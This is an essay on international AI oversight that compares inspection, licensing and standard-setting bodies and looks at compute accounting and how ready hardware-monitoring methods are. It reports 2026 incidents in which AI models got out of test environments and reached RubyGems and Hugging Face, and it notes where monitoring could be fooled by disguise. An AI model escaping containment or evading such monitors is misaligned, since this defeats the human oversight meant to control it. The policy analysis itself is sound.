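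The hardware is also concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. ICAO audits governments worldwide, but an AI auditor's most important work would involve just two, which are also the hardest to penalise. Inspecting companies would at least produce findings about particular models, but only if those two governments let the inspectors in.

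### Models that anyone can copy

A developer can switch off a model it keeps on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot get back copies of weights it has published. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing. Many of these models are also too small to reach the AI Act's threshold.

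If an authority licensed Halden to publish its weights and then changed its mind, it could stop Halden from distributing them but not anyone who already had a copy. Because neither licensing nor inspection can do much after an open release, the authority would have to make the right decision beforehand. This makes inspection before the release much more important, and licensing should not go ahead without it.

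Thieves can also copy a model's weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could be expected to keep out criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Companies may have improved since then. Licensing decisions have little effect once someone has stolen the weights, so security inspections should start before training produces a model worth stealing.

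Gomes thinks strict limits on open models would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. The case shows that people evade controls, but not how many more would do so if open models were harder to get. Gomes would allow open models and put safeguards in the chips that run them.

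### Tests without settled methods

Two competent teams testing the same AI model may get different results, whereas two competent laboratories weighing the same can of uranium should get nearly the same answer. Suppose a model completes a certain hacking task in 10 percent of its attempts. A team that allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while a team that allows ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A licence might depend on which rule was used, even though neither team made a mistake.

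TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate and that evaluating them takes rare expertise and enough time.

Members of the network of AI safety institutes are working out a standard for testing AI models as they run the tests. Since late 2024, groups of members have run joint exercises, giving the same tests to the same models and comparing the results. They have tested models in several languages, and agents as well as chatbots. The main purpose is to learn which details change the result, such as the wording of a question or the number of attempts, so that a score from one country means the same in another.

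The institutes cannot compel a developer to take part because their network has no treaty behind it and gives them no powers beyond those they have at home. Ansari notes that the UK's institute has no legal right to test models before release and does so by agreement with developers. A company that dislikes one report could give the institute less time with its next model or poorer access to it. The EU AI Office, which also works with the network, has a legal right of access, but only under EU law, and it cannot extend that right to Japan or Canada.

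Methods for testing AI systems are unsettled, which strengthens the case for combining inspection with standard-setting and weakens the case for licensing soon. When experts disagree about what a test result means, an inspector can report the disagreement, but a licensing authority still has to grant or refuse the license.

### What an inspector could examine

AI inspectors would have at least five things to look at, and each exposes different secrets.

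| Object | What the inspector would check | What the inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Whether the number of chips and the electricity use match the declaration | Little beyond the size and use of the site |
| Training records | Whether logs, code and data match the declared run | The developer's best training methods |
| Evaluation results | Whether a version chosen by the inspector performs as reported | The abilities of an unreleased model |
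| Security | Whether anyone could steal the weights, and whether test systems are really cut off | Weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| Internal use | What the company's own agents may do, and what they have done | Research plans |

An official who examined all five would know almost everything a rival would want to steal. But one official need not examine them all; someone counting chips, for example, never has to read the training code. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to divide the work among inspectors, whether or not they share an employer. They are also a reason not to pass the most sensitive findings between organisations.

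Internal use is the newest item and probably the hardest to check. A company's own agents can cause harm even if it never releases the model, and Virkkunen's remark suggests the company may not have complete records to show.

The EU has started to write rules for this kind of access. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers the technical means by which developers must give the Commission access to a model, the choice of independent experts and the protection of confidential information. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would make the Commission less dependent on developers, but they would also add another place from which a model could get out.

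### Counting chips instead of software

A common objection to AI inspection is that nobody can count software as the IAEA counts uranium. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing the stock with the records, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the same check would not reveal the copy.

Supporters of inspection reply that the hardware can be counted even if the software can't. As Ansari summarises their reasoning, large training runs need so much equipment and electricity that they are hard to hide, governments can control who gets advanced chips, and the number of calculations in a run is a measurable, if rough, guide to a model's abilities. Belfield adds that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers jointly control has between six and fifty-nine manufacturers.

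Inspectors could then keep a balance for computation that resembles the one for nuclear material:

*unexplained computation = what the chips could have done − declared work − confirmed idle time*

Suppose Halden has 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. In 120 days they could do about 2 × 10^26. If the inspectors cannot explain 1 percent of this, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP is unaccounted for. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold but twice the level at which Scher and colleagues' ban would begin, so how serious the error is could depend on which rule applies. Chips also rarely reach their full speed during training, and inspectors would need good records to tell whether the chips were running slowly or doing hidden work.

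Ansari reviewed twenty methods for monitoring hardware, verifying claims about its use or enforcing limits, and rated how ready each was in April 2026. The methods that would help most with a treaty were the least ready.

| Method | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Ready | They leave out computers that a developer owns |
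| Measuring a site's electricity use | Ready as a rough check | Climate models and other heavy computing look similar |
| Recognising training from patterns in power and network use | Ready where the cloud company cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can split the work among several companies |
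| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Among the least mature | Not ready for checking a treaty |

The method that recognises training from power and network patterns was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but the company designed the counters for finding faults, and they would be a weak check on an owner determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that proper counters would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years. Gomes's plan for safer open models depends on such hardware.

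These ratings come from a review of published work rather than new tests of the devices, so some could be too pessimistic if there has been secret progress. Ansari's standard is also fairly modest. As with the IAEA's seals, it allows hardware that can be tampered with, as long as tampering leaves a trace.

The reply to the software objection is convincing for large training runs but much less so for what happens afterwards. Counting chips can help show that Halden trained no undeclared frontier model in its data centres, but it cannot rule out that someone has a copy of the declared one. A separate body could also do this part of inspection more easily than any other, because chip inspectors need little more from the standard-setters than a numerical threshold.

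### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, already combines some standard-setting with inspection and penalties. It organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

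Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to enforce the law. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers to demand documents, access models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

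It has no general licensing power, so no developer needs its approval before training or releasing a frontier model. If an investigation takes a year, Halden can normally keep selling its model meanwhile. This could matter a great deal, since ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* reports that the whole procedure usually takes months or even years.

The law is least clear about the kind of accident that happened in 2026. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but only once a model has left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could enforce a developer's duty to contain its model only after containment had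 failed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers testing.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Virkkunen, about ten developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about twenty companies about copyright and training data. Along with the requests, the Office sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate models. A body that both inspects and sets standards can do this easily, though a separate inspectorate could have sent guidance written by another body.

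OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November the office had not publicly announced a fine or restricted a model over the incidents.

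Self-reporting has already failed at least once. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an accident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. A prompt report might have drawn attention to the problem two months before the Hugging Face attack, although the AI Office could not yet have punished anyone for failing to report. Uuk describes an open letter calling for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the computation figures.

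The AI Office is also small. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

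A legal right of access may not be enough. The EU's cybersecurity agency tests the most important models itself, but ZDFheute reports that a temporary American export ban delayed the agency's access for months. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. An international inspectorate would face the same risk if one government could withhold the models it needed to inspect, even if its treaty gave it full powers.

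### Where AI ties the functions together

In AI, inspection and standard-setting are hardest to separate where people are still inventing the tests. Whoever evaluates a new model has to decide what to measure, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a dangerous result, and those choices soon become the standard for the next model. Separating the two jobs now would leave the rule-writers guessing. They should become easier to separate as methods settle, and they can already be separated for chip counting, where the rule can be a number. The safety institutes show that the same people can do both jobs without belonging to one international body.

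Licensing depends on inspection more than the reverse. Permission to run risky tests does little good unless someone checks the test environment, and if a body mistakenly permits a company to publish a model's weights, the publication can't be undone. But an inspector's findings are useful even without a licensing system, for example to a national regulator or to the next company that plans a similar test. Inspectors would still need the power to suspend a test during an accident, but they could have that power without any say over which models a company may train or sell.

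## Whether states would accept all three functions, and in what order

Inspectors can suspend a dangerous AI test only in a country that has let them in. Every power an international body receives gives some government another reason not to join, so a body with all three functions could have too few members to be effective.

### Deep agreements and wide ones

Political scientists call an agreement deep if it makes governments behave very differently than they would without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used this definition in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* to answer scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises even though breaches are rarely punished. Those scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording or a lack of money and staff, and thought punishment was mostly unnecessary. Downs and colleagues replied that many of the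 treaties had required little, and that deeper agreements need larger penalties because governments can gain more by breaking them.

In money terms, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*gain from cheating < chance of getting caught × cost of the penalty*

Suppose Halden's government would gain $2 billion by letting the company skip a required test. If other countries have a 50 percent chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion to deter this. If inspections raise the chance to 90 percent, a penalty of about $2.2 billion is enough. But if an international authority can refuse to license the model, ignoring a refusal might be worth $10 billion, and the penalty has to exceed about $11 billion even with inspections. These figures are invented, but they show why licensing probably requires more of governments than the other two functions. Inspection is also demanding, but it lets members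 deter violations by threatening smaller penalties.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) argues that a body that starts with the keenest states and admits others later can end up with deeper rules than one that includes every state from the start. This approach is difficult to apply to AI because the keenest governments have few of the laboratories.

Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements in *The Continent of International Law* (2016). She argues that governments choose the details of a treaty to fit the problem, for example by limiting its duration when they are unsure how it will turn out. Several countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them permanently under the NPT, so the treaty first ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A government might likewise accept AI inspectors for three years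 but not permanently. But a country that had pulled ahead in AI by then could demand better terms for renewal.

### What governments could get in return

A body with more tasks may also attract more members, if some of the tasks benefit them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best example. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member has since ratified it, although its obligations are demanding. But the United States was one of its main supporters, and American chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes.

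Many governments want something similar for AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. A UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Many governments would probably join an institution that paid for chips and staff if they accepted common rules and audits in return.

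But few of these countries have a frontier developer to inspect. The United States and China would have to provide most of the benefits, so they would need a different offer, which for China might be advanced chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap. Trading chips for inspections would give each side something, but VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China.

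This argument supports adding assistance to a body's work, but not necessarily licensing. The IAEA offers assistance and inspects, but it does not license reactors. An international licence could benefit companies if it replaced separate applications in many countries, as an EASA certificate does in Europe. But few national licences for frontier models exist, so for now Halden would mostly have an extra application to file.

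### How long older bodies waited

| Body | Began work | First compulsory inspections or audits | Years | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | 1972, when the first safeguards agreement under the NPT took effect | 15 | Fear that many more countries would get nuclear weapons |
| ICAO | 1947 | 1999 | 52 | A rise in accidents, and American checks on foreign regulators |
| IMO | 1958 | 2016 | 58 | Tanker disasters, then ten years of voluntary audits |
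| FATF | 1989 | About 1991 | 2 | Part of the plan almost from the start |
| OPCW | 1997 | 1997 | Under 1 | Part of the founding treaty |
| Seabed Authority | 1994 | No standing inspectorate yet | 32 so far | |

The IAEA had inspected countries since the 1960s, but only under arrangements those countries had chosen. The OPCW looks faster than it was, because governments had spent more than a decade negotiating the treaty and its inspections, and the treaty took another four years to come into force.

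FATF began with sixteen members and no treaty, and its members were soon evaluating one another. In IPS Journal, the former OECD official cites FATF and the International Energy Agency, which was created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, as evidence that governments can move quickly in a crisis. The official also recommends copying the reviews under the OECD's anti-bribery treaty, where members approve each report by "consensus minus one" so that the country under review can't block it.

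Crises do not reliably lead to inspections. Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, but only six years later, and safety reviews remained voluntary after Fukushima. The accidents of 2026 have so far led to new questions from the EU, a voluntary accord and several declarations.

### Small in membership or small in powers

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of nine in the two years FATF took and by a factor of about 14 million in the fifteen years the IAEA took. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but an AI inspectorate can't follow the IAEA's timetable.

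Starting with weak powers and a large membership, as ICAO and the IMO did, looks like a poor strategy for AI. This approach gave ICAO decades of standards to audit against by 1999, and its nearly universal membership meant that the audits covered almost every country. But aviation standards go out of date slowly, and countries could refuse unsafe foreign airlines before the audits began. A large AI body that only wrote standards might still not have agreed to inspections by the time the models it was concerned about were several generations old.

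Starting with strong powers and few members, as FATF did, looks better. Founders could also write later steps into the treaty. For example, inspections of test facilities could begin after two years unless two thirds of the members voted against them, much as the IMO's technical rules take effect unless enough governments object. Some governments would refuse to sign such a treaty, so founders would still face a trade-off between strong powers and wide membership. But supporters of inspection would not have to win a second negotiation.

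The case for starting small also depends on the group covering enough of the industry to make inspection worthwhile. Sixteen governments could cover much of the world's banking in 1989, but a group of that size without the United States and China would cover little of frontier AI.

### The Paris declaration

Governments have made the most progress on testing methods. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), signed on 9 November, commits governments and companies to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that others can compare them. They also want to agree on how to classify incidents.

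The declaration treats safety standards differently. National authorities will establish or recognise them and oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators. That is close to the plan by Trager and colleagues, except that nobody audits the authorities. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use, which many earlier pledges did not cover. But they will support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under Downs and colleagues' definition, a promise to continue existing practice has no depth.

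The Dutch government lists nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories of the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron was citing 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the list has probably grown. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement. Macron wants to add some by making agreement with its principles a condition for access to markets.

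### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks later, in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, calling on governments to develop a global framework within the next year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The contents he listed include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica).

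Guterres did not say who would do the overseeing. Mediafax reports that the summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, and that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wanted the framework to help each country build its own system for assessing risks. Guterres also said countries should not assume one model would suit everybody, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). "Independent oversight" could therefore mean an international inspectorate or a national regulator that companies do not control. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get governments to choose between the two.

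### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put most of its effort into a new institution of its own. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. China was the first to approve the agreement, and the organization was still preparing for full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

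WAICO's stated aims are access, training and rules, not inspecting or licensing developers. The agreement sets no conditions on members' political systems and promises to help developing countries shape technical standards, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. At the launch, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He wanted humans to stay in control of AI but objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

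So far, WAICO has offered its members many benefits and imposed few obligations, which helps explain why it has grown quickly. It could add obligations later, but a government that joined for the training has not agreed to admit inspectors. WAICO does not have to compete with the September Call, since Kazakhstan supports both. The greater danger is that the two produce incompatible standards.

Since 2023 China has required many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch, which works much like a licence. It therefore does not object to licensing as such, but it would give up far more if it let an international body decide which services could launch.

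### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries were still developing the channel on 12 November.

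Even this modest arrangement would require a small shared standard and a reporting duty in each country, though no inspectors or licences. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

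### The newest proposals and the next meetings

On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said that the EU should initiate an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed putting outside evaluators in AI laboratories. Two days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for a "global technology stability board", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon would not say whether other countries had agreed to set one up.

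| | Standard-setting | Inspection | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris signatories | Common testing methods; national safety standards | Independent evaluators under national oversight | Not proposed |
| Guterres | Shared safety measures and testing | Independent evaluation; no inspectorate named | Not proposed |
| China | A role for WAICO | No offer to admit foreign inspectors | National only |
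| United States | Exchanges of best practice | Auditors whom the companies choose | Rejects a global regulator |
| Canada | Recommendations from a stability board | Monitoring, not yet defined | Not proposed |

The United States is due to host the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. As host, it has a large say over the agenda, so a global regulator is unlikely to be on it. The UN General Assembly's informal meeting on responsible AI is on 15 December. Biometric Update describes that meeting as a way to build support before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Dialogue will be a better test of whether governments have started work on Guterres's framework.

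### Without the United States or China

According to the figures Gomes cites, a body would cover about a quarter of the world's AI supercomputing performance without the United States, about 85 percent without China, and about a tenth without either.

Of the three functions, standard-setting would lose the least. The EU could apply the body's tests to any model that a company wants to sell in Europe, and several American companies have already signed the Paris declaration. But the standard-setters would learn about new training methods later, because most of the people who invent them would work outside the body's reach.

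Inspection would depend on companies' consent. EASA was able to examine the 737 MAX closely because Boeing wanted to sell it in Europe, and an AI developer might open its records for the same reason. But the developer's government could forbid this, and the temporary American export ban has already delayed European tests of important models. Inspectors also could not look for undeclared training runs. They could still test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, because anyone can download them without permission.

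Of the three functions, licensing would be weakened most if the countries where developers work did not join. Training, risky tests and internal use all take place in those countries, so the body could refuse only the release of a model, and only in its members' markets. Refusing release would not have prevented any of the 2026 accidents, and it can't keep out a model that anyone can download. EU authorities can already have a model withdrawn from the European market, so a licence from the new body would add little there.

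Neither of the two powers is likely to admit inspectors first, since each would fear exposing its laboratories while the other's stayed closed. The closest precedent may be a bilateral one, the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades, but under the treaty the two countries began inspecting each other's bases in the same month of 1988. They needed no international inspectorate or shared licensing authority, although the allies that hosted their missiles also had to agree to inspections.

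Other governments could start with the developers they have. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Black Forest Labs in Germany all signed the Paris declaration, and inspectors could learn to check a test environment at these firms before they have to do so at a larger company. The firms might reasonably object to a burden their American competitors escape, so the members would probably have to offer them something, such as computing power or a certificate recognized in every member country. The IAEA's inspectors had about ten years of practice before the NPT made their work compulsory. AI inspectors would get much less, but even a year or two would help if another accident led the United States or China to reconsider.
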